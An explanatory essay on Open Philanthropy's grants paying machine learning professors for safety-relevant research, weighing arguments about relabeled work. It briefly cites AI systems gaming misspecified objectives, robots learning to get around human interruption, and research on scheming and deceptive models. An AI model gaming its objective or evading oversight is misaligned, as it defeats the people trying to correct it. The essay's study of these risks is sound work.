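# Paying mainstream machine learning academics to do safety-relevant research

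## How Open Philanthropy's grants to machine learning professors worked

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that has since changed its name, has funded work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence since 2015. In 2017 it began paying professors of machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, to do research it hoped would make advanced AI safer. Many of these professors were known for their work on other problems. The grants usually lasted three or four years, mostly paid for graduate students, and often let the professor choose what to study.

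Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In announcing the change, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

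Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced systems cause harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), an early write-up from the funder, named two routes to it: people might misuse a powerful system on purpose, or the system might cause a catastrophic accident. Accidents can happen because a designer typically gives a learning system a numerical score to maximize, and the score is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, a proposal that Open Philanthropy funded in 2017, Levine and Dragan gave the example of a mobile robot told to deliver a container of liquid, which may find the job easier if it empties the container first. They thought it plausible that the number of such loopholes grows exponentially with the complexity of the robot's surroundings. The fear is of the same gap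 between score and intention in a far more capable system, which might also learn to get around the people trying to correct it.

Research is safety-relevant if it lowers catastrophic risk, regardless of its authors' motives or what they call it. A paper on self-driving cars may therefore qualify, and having "AI safety" in the title isn't enough to make a paper safety-relevant.

### What a university does with a research grant

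A grant "to Percy Liang" is formally a grant to Stanford. The university receives the money and keeps the accounts, while the professor who leads the project (the principal investigator) chooses the problems and the people. Much of the money pays for students and junior researchers. Open Philanthropy's $114,000 grant for Cihang Xie's work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, covered salaries and other costs for two graduate students. According to Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research*, a grant of $520,000 over four years was meant to let three students and a postdoctoral researcher work with Chris Maddison.

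A grant can also move with a professor to a new university. Chaowei Xiao received a three-year, $200,000 grant at Arizona State University in August 2022 and later left for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to a March 2024 update to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, the remaining $180,707 went with him.

Universities charge grants for overhead, which covers shared costs such as buildings, administrators and libraries. The rate depends on the funder, and foundations usually pay less than government agencies do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that ran a grant competition for AI safety in 2015, capped overhead at 15% of each grant. GiveWell reported that some applicants did not know when or whether to negotiate overhead with their universities.

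Money in a laboratory is interchangeable, so a grant for safety research may not increase the amount of it. Suppose a professor has ten students, three of whom already work on making models reliable, and pays those three from a government grant with loose terms. A foundation then offers to pay for three students working on reliability. She could hire three new students, which would add three reliability researchers. Or she could move her current three onto the foundation's grant and use the freed government money to pay three students to study image generation. In both cases, the foundation sees three students working on reliability and its name in the acknowledgments.

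The redirected share of a grant is the fraction of the funded work that the lab would not have done without the grant. In the example, it is 100% if the professor hires new reliability researchers and zero if she moves her existing ones onto the grant. The lab grows by three people in both cases, so even at zero the grant adds researchers, though not in the subject the foundation meant to support. Most real labs will fall somewhere in between. Government grants with tight terms make such a move harder, and a professor who cares about the foundation's subject may not want to make it.

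In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known figures in deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) described the lab as "already fairly well-funded" and its ability to use more money as somewhat limited. Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount. Two colleagues at McGill University, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, received $200,000 a year between them on the same basis. Asking professors how much more they could use guards against giving a lab more than it can spend. It does less to ensure that the grant funds additional research, since a professor can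 truthfully name a sum that would be useful for safety research and still have done part of that research without it.

### The 2017 grant to Percy Liang

The best-documented faculty grant went to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. Open Philanthropy first gave him a smaller planning grant of $25,000 in March 2017. *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* explains that this money let him spend significant time on the funder's inquiry into whether to support his group.

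The full award of $1,337,600 followed in May, covering four years from July 2017 to July 2021 in roughly equal yearly parts. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda, and the grant would also support about three graduate students. Divided among three students, the total comes to about $111,000 per student per year, which also had to cover any other costs charged to the grant.

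Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists four topics, from which he would start with a subset:

- Robustness is a model's ability to keep working on unusual inputs or on inputs chosen to make it fail. Liang's topic was the deliberate kind, which researchers call adversarial attacks: someone alters an image slightly, say, and the model takes one object for another.
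- Verification means checking that the software of a machine learning system does what its design requires.
- "Knowing what you don't know" concerns confidence. A well-calibrated model that reports 90% confidence is right about nine times in ten.
- "Natural language" supervision would let people specify goals through dialogue, in English or in an engineered language.

The work on language bears most directly on the robot that empties its container, because it concerns how people tell a system what they want. A funder with no interest in catastrophe might well have supported the other topics. Liang argued that he could make progress on these topics that experiments would verify, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risk, although this would be much harder to evaluate. He also expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliability related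 to risks from advanced AI, which might bring more and better researchers to work on those risks.

The funder wanted this and similar grants to top AI researchers to build a pipeline of younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and further establish AI safety as a field. Only the technical goal depends directly on what the papers contain. A lab could publish nothing useful against catastrophic risk and still train a student who later works on it, and a well-known professor's involvement could make the subject more respectable whatever the results. This makes it harder to judge whether the grants succeeded.

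Two technical advisors reviewed Liang's research description. Both recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of some parts of the research. Open Philanthropy attributed its own disagreements with Liang largely to differing intuitions about which directions were promising, and noted that he had once persuaded its program officer, Daniel Dewey, of the usefulness of a line of research that Dewey had doubted. It chose not to settle these disagreements in advance and made an open-agenda grant, meaning that Liang could choose the research problems and change them as he went.

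Open Philanthropy relied on conversations with grantees instead of a fixed plan. It expected an in-depth update about every six months, and informal talks perhaps monthly if both sides had time. Its list of questions for these meetings covered how the research was going, whether the team had formed new perspectives or changed its priorities, and whether Open Philanthropy could help in other ways, but not what the lab would have been doing without the money.

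Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew Liang's grant based on the advisors' view of the work, his proposed next steps, and how well the program had served as a pipeline for students. It thought the most likely reason to stop was that Liang might decide that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) did not suit him or his students. It later gave Stanford a further $1.5 million over three years for his research. Open Philanthropy said it would probably not renew Bengio's grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find particularly promising.

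### The wider run of faculty grants

At the University of California, Berkeley, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan received $1,450,016 in two gifts on much the same pattern. Each would devote about 20% of their time to the project, with help from four graduate students, and under Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* they could adjust their focus. Their proposal shows how hard it can be to separate new work from old. Levine and Dragan said they would build on ongoing research into robots that learn continuously, and they argued in one section that the project met the program's priorities. But they also planned to physically stop robots mid-task to see whether the robots would learn to get around human oversight. That experiment came out of the literature on AI safety, and an ordinary robotics project would have had little reason to run it.

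Other Berkeley grants had broader descriptions. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* describes support for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar to study how generative models, which learn to produce data such as images, might make systems more robust and easier to interpret. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes support for Jacob Steinhardt to fund students working on robustness, on learning what people value, and on combining many people's preferences.

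By 2021 one subject dominated. Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes Xie's work as adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The same words recur in Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, on a grant to Robin Jia, and in the funder's descriptions of four other grants. The main faculty grants from 2017 to 2022 were these:

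| Year | Researchers | University | Amount | Term | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Percy Liang | Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 years | Reliability and natural-language supervision | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup | Montréal and McGill | $2,400,000 | 4 years | AI safety, open agenda | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Sergey Levine, Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Misspecified objectives in robots | Open Philanthropy |
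| 2018 | Pieter Abbeel, Aviv Tamar | UC Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 3 years | Generative models, robustness, interpretability | Good Ventures |
| 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Robustness, value learning | Good Ventures |
| 2020 | Chris Maddison | Toronto | $520,000 | 4 years | Understanding and controlling learning systems | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
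| 2021 | Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | David Krueger | Cambridge | $250,000 | 4 years | Machine learning | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
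| 2021 | Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness, unfamiliar data | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Percy Liang | Stanford | $1,500,000 | 3 years | AI safety and alignment | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |

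These awards add up to about $13.3 million. The three from 2017 make up nearly two-fifths of that, and the seven for adversarial robustness total about $3.6 million. The table excludes grants to whole centers and Open Philanthropy's separate fellowship, which supported PhD students directly.

Established faculty here means professors who earned a reputation in machine learning before, and apart from, any work on catastrophic risk. Bengio fits that description, but other recipients already had ties to AI safety or to Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt was already advising Open Philanthropy on AI safety in 2017, two years before his grant, and Maddison had held one of its fellowships. Dragan and Abbeel were on the founding team of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a safety center under the computer scientist Stuart Russell that Open Philanthropy had helped to establish. A grant to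 someone already committed to the subject may let them do more of it, but it hardly brings in an outsider.

### The 2015 precedent

Open Philanthropy had already helped pay academics for this kind of work. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which then invited research proposals on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 alongside roughly $6 million of Musk's money. GiveWell described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

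Liang was among the winners. The Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* records $255,160 for his project, which covered models that keep working when conditions change and systems that detect when their assumptions have failed. Both ideas resemble items on his 2017 list. The later grant was more than five times as large as the institute's. The institute's money may have drawn him toward safety, or he may have been heading for these problems anyway and found successive funders who liked them.

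The competition's small grants were a weakness. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. The institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and GiveWell suspected that tight budgets helped discourage some strong proposals from leading institutions, leaving deep learning poorly represented. Two years later, Open Philanthropy funded Bengio's lab directly.

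Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its share of the 2015 money had changed. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), it counted about eight of the 37 projects as below the line for funding when it decided to contribute. Six of those had gone fairly well by their first-year reports, but Open Philanthropy could not be sure its money had made the difference, since the institute might have trimmed other grants to fund some of the eight anyway. Open Philanthropy also judged, with low confidence, that nine promising projects across the whole competition would probably not have happened without the program. Another eight grants had gone to people and organizations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects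 regardless.

The update, published in April 2017, ends with a worry about relabeling, the practice of describing already planned research as safety research to get or keep funding. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that were nominally about safety but would in practice "continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". In May it awarded Liang four years of support on an open agenda, and the grants to Montreal and Berkeley followed before the end of the year. The worry about relabeling raises the question of what research these grants funded that would not have happened otherwise.

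## The case for paying established faculty

A grant to a professor can be worth making even if her lab would have done much of the research anyway, because it could still help the funder train younger researchers and make safety research respectable. Supporters also argue that professors are unusually good at problems with a clear measure of success, and that a small community with its own funders and forums needs outsiders to catch its mistakes. These arguments are independent, and different evidence bears on each.

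### Students and standing

Students in machine learning tend to work on whatever their advisor works on, which is usually what the advisor has grants for. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made this point in *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of Effective Altruism Forum posts that argues for involving the wider field. A professor trains many students over a career, and some of them become professors too, so funding one lab can also influence what their students work on.

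Methods in machine learning also go out of date quickly, which Hendrycks and Woodside saw as a reason to invest in people. They wrote that language-processing techniques from before BERT, a model Google released in 2018, were almost entirely irrelevant by 2022. Someone who worried about AI in the late 2000s would have struggled to invent a method that was still useful in 2022. But if more researchers had turned to safety then, many more professors would have been working on it by 2022, with students of their own. By this reasoning, a 2017 grant could be worthwhile for drawing researchers into safety even if nobody still reads the papers it funded.

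The argument holds only if students on these grants go into work on catastrophic risk more often than similar students in the same departments, and only if the grants cause the difference. Some students will have picked the lab because they already cared about the subject.

The shortage that such grants address may have changed since 2017. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) that academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, had grown roughly twentyfold in three years. These students lack advisors. Grants can help by bringing more professors into the subject, but not by paying for more students in labs that are already full.

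The second argument concerns reputation. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote off work on existential risk as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. A doctoral student who chooses a subject with that reputation may spend five years on work that hiring committees dismiss. A famous professor risks much less, and her involvement gives students elsewhere a precedent to cite.

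If a professor's standing makes a subject safe for others to work on, colleagues and their students whom the funder never paid should take it up after she does, and sooner than people in departments without such a professor. A general rise in interest would not be enough to show this effect, because the success of ChatGPT and its rivals would have produced one anyway.

### Writing for academics

Hendrycks had already tried to bring academics in. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, gave machine learning researchers a list of problems they could start on at once. The problems fell under four headings:

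- Robustness covers withstanding attacks and rare events.
- Monitoring covers detecting misuse and unexpected behavior.
- Alignment covers building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- External safety covers dangers in how people and institutions handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

Two of the four writers had support from Open Philanthropy: Steinhardt through his 2019 faculty grant, and Hendrycks through one of its fellowships.

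The paper defines safety research as emphasizing "long-term and long-tail risks", and it barely mentions human extinction. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, that he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) because most academics would not consider research agendas devoted only to AGI. He said they also left existential risk implicit, or wrote of "permanent catastrophe", so that readers would not dismiss the paper needlessly.

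Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. By his hand count, about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, were about safety. The effective altruism community was far too small to close that gap, and he doubted that philosophical arguments would win over other researchers. He proposed attracting them with interesting problems and rewarding safety work with prestige. He also thought that a field unwilling to deal with present risks would be harder to persuade to work on unfamiliar ones. He told alignment researchers to stop sneering at people who worked on adversarial attacks or who weren't effective altruists.

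Researchers could give two different reasons for working on the same problem. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues introduced adversarial robustness with the example of criminals who disguise malware to get past a detector. A year later Hendrycks and Woodside described a future in which one AI system scores actions using a model of human values and another tries to maximize that score. If the first system is easy to fool, the second may find actions that score well but are terrible for people. The 2021 paper also contains a version of this argument in a later section, along with passages on deceptive and power-seeking systems, so an attentive reader could have worked out what worried Hendrycks and his colleagues.

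Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give some support to the diagnosis in *AI Safety for Everyone*, arguing that tying AI safety so closely to existential risk puts off researchers who work on safe and reliable systems. But they object to the framing itself, whereas Hendrycks left existential risk out of his pitch but was still motivated by it.

The drawback of recruiting people this way is that someone who joins for an interesting puzzle has no particular reason to stay with the version of it that matters for catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside conceded that research with a less direct link to its purpose is more likely to drift, especially when the people doing it never shared that purpose. They wanted researchers and grantmakers who cared about existential risk to keep checking that the work stayed relevant. Their case for bringing in the wider field therefore assumes an attentive funder. Open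 Philanthropy's regular conversations with grantees gave it a chance to check this, and its decisions on renewing grants gave it some leverage.

### Measurable problems and the limit on capabilities

*Pragmatic AI Safety* combines the research habits of machine learning, a rule against advancing capabilities, and attention to both AI systems and the people and institutions around them.

The first argument for paying professors is that they know how to make progress. Machine learning researchers take a distant goal, such as a computer that can see, and break off a smaller problem that they can measure. Many groups then compete on the same score, and anonymous reviewers judge their papers. The standard example is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Techniques that researchers developed to sort those pictures also worked on many other tasks. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet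 won the ImageNet contest and set off the boom in deep learning. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant proposed that the safety community should create the ImageNet of alignment and leave academics to build its AlexNet.

Another participant doubted that academics were better at solving well-defined problems. He thought Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. A supporter of academia answered that LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. Academics also have less computing power. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, according to Transformer, and no university lab has close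 to that many. Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

This argument holds only if academic groups can improve scores on benchmarks that track danger, and if the gains carry over to systems much more capable than the ones they tested. Adversarial robustness was not an encouraging case in 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that after years of work by many researchers, no model matched human robustness even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. They gave the subject their top rating for importance and their lowest for neglectedness. Seven of Open Philanthropy's faculty grants were for work on it. Hendrycks and Woodside did see gaps in the research, such as defenses for very large models and defenses against unforeseen kinds of attack. A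 grant aimed at one of those gaps would probably add more than another grant for adversarial robustness in general.

The second pillar limits which research the argument covers, because safety and capabilities often improve together. Hendrycks and Woodside compared how accurately image models classified ordinary pictures with how well they detected pictures unlike those in their training data. More accurate models generally did better on both. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, which might also bring dangerous systems closer. Improving accuracy would not be enough for safety either, since on the trend they found, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% at detecting unfamiliar pictures, where guessing would score 50%.

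Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection has only moved along the trend. One that adds two points of detection and leaves accuracy unchanged has made the model safer for its level of capability. If *b* is the slope of the trend, the part of a safety gain that capability does not explain is

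safety gain − (*b* × capability gain).

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to keep advances in capabilities to a minimum, as well as to get a positive number here. A method that adds four points of accuracy and five of detection gets a positive number but still advances capabilities. They also wanted papers to report measurements of both effects, because researchers who rely on intuition can convince themselves of almost anything.

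The rule matters more as the field grows, because thousands of academics following their own interests cannot coordinate to weigh each project case by case, as a handful of careful people can. Most of these academics also like making models more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that safety progress might one day require some advance in capabilities, and that safer systems are easier to sell, which could speed up deployment. They thought this second effect was much smaller than that of direct work on capabilities.

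Some subjects meet this standard easily. Most work on adversarial robustness for images does not improve ordinary accuracy, and the usual defense lowers it. Other subjects need a narrower definition. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred studying honesty, meaning that a model asserts only what it believes, to studying how to make its beliefs true, because that requires the model to know more. They were wary of training models on human ratings of answers, since people tend to prefer answers from smarter models. By this standard, the adversarial robustness grants carried little danger, but the grant to Abbeel and Tamar for work on generative models needed closer watching because generating better data is a capability.

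The third pillar gives another reason to consider universities. Hendrycks and Woodside expected very few people to set the direction of research on the most advanced systems, and thought that many of today's top researchers could be among them. Most of those researchers were unsympathetic to safety, and money alone would not change their minds, because people who choose academia over a company salary usually care more about the problems they work on than about money. Finding them a good problem and paying them to work on it might change their minds. That change in attitude among the people who eventually build advanced systems could matter more than any technique the grants produced.

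### The argument from insularity

The last argument is that working apart from universities can leave safety researchers prone to groupthink. Transformer, an online publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that the field has built its own institutions. Young researchers can train in programs such as MATS, get funding from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, and publish on LessWrong, an online forum, without ever dealing with a mainstream department. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and their colleagues are often also their friends and partners. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. Transformer argued that people in such a small community can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can dominate everyone's priorities.

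Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers warned in 2025 that studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago and saw what they hoped to see. Krueger has collected the reasons that safety researchers outside academia give for not publishing in machine learning venues. They say that the people they want to talk to already work with them, that they don't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they are too busy.

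Academic review has serious faults. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years anywhere else. Overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do the job. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS had two committees judge the same tenth of the submissions, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the roughly 77% expected by chance. Hendrycks and Woodside, who recounted the experiment, still thought review worth having, because young researchers seldom hear blunt criticism from strangers any other way.

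The safety community may also be less like-minded than it looks from outside. In interviews with 17 safety experts, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. That is evidence against groupthink about strategy, but weaker evidence against groupthink about experimental methods, where people who disagree about the future may still share blind spots.

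Paying outsiders would be worthwhile if they found errors that safety researchers had missed, and those researchers changed their methods or conclusions as a result. The critique of research on scheming would be an example if it led people to run those experiments differently. Complaints that the field is insular show only that there may be such errors to find.

The article also supports contact with academia in general more strongly than it supports faculty grants. Safety researchers could submit their papers to conferences, or hire critics to check them, without paying for anyone's students. Funding a professor also makes her less of an outsider. Krueger has a personal interest in the question, since he received one of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2021. Transformer's funding calls for the same caution, although its article criticizes the circle its funder belongs to.

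### Whether research skill carries over

Professors built their reputations on current problems, and they may have no useful views about systems that do not exist yet. One participant in *The role of academia in AI Safety* expected advanced AI to differ so much from current systems that work on current ones would not help much. He thought progress would come from a few people who understand alignment deeply, and that the pressure to publish pushes academics toward parts of the problem they can finish quickly. Supporters reply that good researchers can learn a new subject. In the same discussion, the original poster cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as believing that an academic research record is the best sign that someone will do well in safety research.

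*Pragmatic AI Safety* contains evidence against that reply. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that when deep learning took over, most of the leading figures in older kinds of machine learning switched to it but no longer stood out. The exceptions included some computer vision professors whose earlier work had taught them similar skills. Hendrycks and Woodside did find that success persists within machine learning, though their data cover a short period in one field. Among researchers who published their first lead-author paper at a top conference in 2015, citations to their papers from 2016 and 2017 correlated at 0.55 with citations to their papers from 2018 to 2020. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that nobody should expect a star in one area to be a star in another by default.

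Skill probably carries over best when the new problem resembles the old one. A professor who has spent a decade making classifiers reliable is well placed to look for hidden triggers in a model, or to make its stated confidence more accurate. Her record is much weaker evidence that she can tell which problems will matter for catastrophic risk. That favors specified grants, in which the funder names the question or the product it wants, over open-agenda grants like those Open Philanthropy gave to Liang and Bengio, which let the professor choose the problem.

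But the funder's side may be no better at choosing. Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that when he gathered comments on the 2021 paper, well-informed researchers often gave him opposite advice, with some dismissing as unimportant the same alignment problems that others thought most critical. Open Philanthropy's two advisors had also disagreed about parts of Liang's plan. If people who have thought about catastrophic risk for years cannot agree on which problems matter, a professor's lack of settled views is a smaller handicap, and a funder has less reason to overrule her. Open-agenda grants would prove worthwhile if professors who chose freely kept picking problems that people worried about catastrophe later came to value. Liang had once won over Dewey, the funder's program officer, in this way.

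## The case that the grants paid for relabeled work

An open-agenda grant depends on the professor choosing problems that matter for catastrophic risk. Critics expect her to keep the problems she already had and describe them differently. Their argument has five steps:

1. A professor has a research program she likes, students to pay, and a constant need for money.
2. A funder offers money for safety research.
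3. Describing her program as safety research costs her a few paragraphs in a proposal and perhaps a sentence at the start of each paper.
4. The funder cannot easily tell a changed program from a changed description.
5. Conferences, journals and hiring committees go on rewarding the old program, so even a professor who meant to change has reasons to drift back.

Relabeling doesn't require anyone to lie. A professor who has spent years on adversarial attacks may sincerely believe that they matter for advanced AI, and she may be right. Sometimes the funder supplies the label. Open Philanthropy used the phrase "as a means to improve AI safety" in its own descriptions of six robustness grants, so the phrase isn't evidence of what the professors told the funder.

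The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. To measure relabeling directly, a funder would have to compare the lab's papers with the ones it would have written without the grant, and those don't exist. The lab's earlier work is only a limited substitute. Machine learning changed so much between 2017 and 2021 that many labs would have changed subjects anyway, and a lab that kept its old subject might have dropped it without the grant.

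### Yudkowsky on paying accomplished outsiders

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Transformer traces the modern field of alignment to his work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argued that a funder can't pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million apiece and expect great alignment work. These are people whose talent outsiders can easily see, because results in their fields can be checked quickly. Yudkowsky thought they might do less well without quick feedback, and that they had chosen a field that would display their talent, which may not be the field that most needed it. He also thought the ability to do alignment work was so rare that any given genius probably lacks it.

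Machine learning researchers can use benchmarks to find out within days whether an idea worked. Hendrycks and Woodside cited the field's habit of measurement as a reason to involve professors. Yudkowsky thought the same habit might leave professors helpless on the problems that matter most.

He was also pessimistic about anyone who had waited for a persuasive argument before worrying about AI. He thought people who could notice the dangers unprompted were more likely to be able to work on them, and admitted he didn't know how to teach that ability. A program meant to win over established faculty is bound to recruit many people who needed persuading.

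Yudkowsky did not think funders could correct for this. He said that neither the newcomers nor their funders could tell good work from bad unless he checked everything himself, which he lacked the stamina to do. He described AI safety as a field of people who pick problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He expected a billion dollars to produce "mostly noise" and drown out what little progress others were making.

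He conceded that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties, have a better chance than a random person of contributing something important. This fits the faculty grants fairly well, since much of the money went to graduate students, who are often in their twenties. Whether they were interested and had done the reading depended on whom the professors hired.

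Yudkowsky saw somewhat more hope in separating rewards from advances. A funder would credibly promise large payments for good work once it was done, and would separately advance money to people who seemed likely to do some. The funder could pay rewards without guessing in advance which professor would succeed, but would still need a judge who can recognize success, and he said there are hardly any. A professor also can't pay a student this year out of a prize she may win in five years, so most of the money for university labs would still have to come as advances.

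His argument rests on his own judgment of the field. In the passages on funding, he doesn't examine any grants or compare funded papers with unfunded ones. The disagreement between Open Philanthropy's advisors over Liang's plan lends some support to his doubts about funders. But his argument applies to almost everyone in AI safety, including the nonprofits that might have received the money instead, so it gives little reason to move a grant from a Stanford lab to a safety organization in Berkeley.

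### The forum criticisms

A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of government funding made a related argument. Asked to imagine $100 billion a year for alignment, the contributor predicted an influx of people whose projects were nominally about alignment but useless for solving it. These people would soon make up more than 90% of the field. Because typical researchers decide which papers become popular, and reviewers come from the same group, attention, and then grants, would go to work that met the newcomers' standards. The few people doing useful work would have trouble finding each other, and beginners would learn from the wrong people. Cancer research can progress despite a good deal of waste because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no equivalent test.

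The contributor illustrated this with a folk tale. A farmer catches a leprechaun and makes him point out the tree where his gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree, makes the leprechaun promise not to remove it, and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Relabeling could likewise do damage even if every good project kept its funding, because the label would no longer help anyone find those projects.

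The argument fits the faculty grants poorly. The main ones came to about $13.3 million over six years, less than a seven-thousandth of the imagined budget for a single year. The contributor also exempted existing private funders to some extent, saying that most of them understood the problem well enough to choose among projects. Another participant disagreed and said, from observation and conversations with funders, that most AI safety grantmakers decide based on superficial markers. A third pointed out that machine learning is huge and, as far as they knew, largely publicly funded, yet makes good progress. The reply was that machine learning has quick feedback, and that a field that follows quick feedback will neglect the most dangerous problems. Nobody in the exchange had data on safety grants.

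Another commenter came closest to estimating how common relabeling was. The Future of Life Institute keeps a public list of academics interested in AI existential safety, and has offered PhD fellowships to students whose advisors confirm that they will support such work. The commenter knew roughly a dozen of the listed professors at least slightly, and guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory research. In the commenter's view, the rest had an incentive to confirm their support because it brought in funding.

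The estimate is weaker than it sounds. The commenter said it might be wrong and asked for more data. The estimate also concerned exploratory work on the core of alignment, for which nobody can yet write a technical specification. A professor who refused to supervise that work might still run a good project on detecting deception in language models. The professors also came from the institute's list, not from a list of Open Philanthropy's grantees. The commenter proposed that funders tell students outright that conferences, peer reviewers and professors cannot judge success at this kind of research. That would weaken the fifth step of the relabeling argument, although students would still need jobs afterward.

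Another LessWrong critic argued that Open Philanthropy was relying on future AI systems to help solve alignment, and was paying for techniques that would fail on systems far more capable than people. According to the critic, the funder could buy progress on those techniques from academics who did not deeply understand the challenge, and could assess the results fairly easily, while theory, which is harder to assess, was underfunded. As evidence, the critic cited two people they had met who had more or less burned out because the available jobs involved work they thought would not matter, and said such views were common in the most competent circles the critic knew.

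Two acquaintances and the opinion of a social circle are weak evidence about a grantmaker's portfolio, but the pattern of faculty grants partly fits the charge. Seven of the fifteen main grants went to adversarial robustness, where a lab can report the percentage of attacks that a model withstands. Open Philanthropy also knew about the trade-off when it funded Liang, who had pointed it out himself. But Bengio's grant had an open agenda and no benchmark attached, and a funder that only wanted easily checked results would be unlikely to make such a grant.

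### "Safetywashing"

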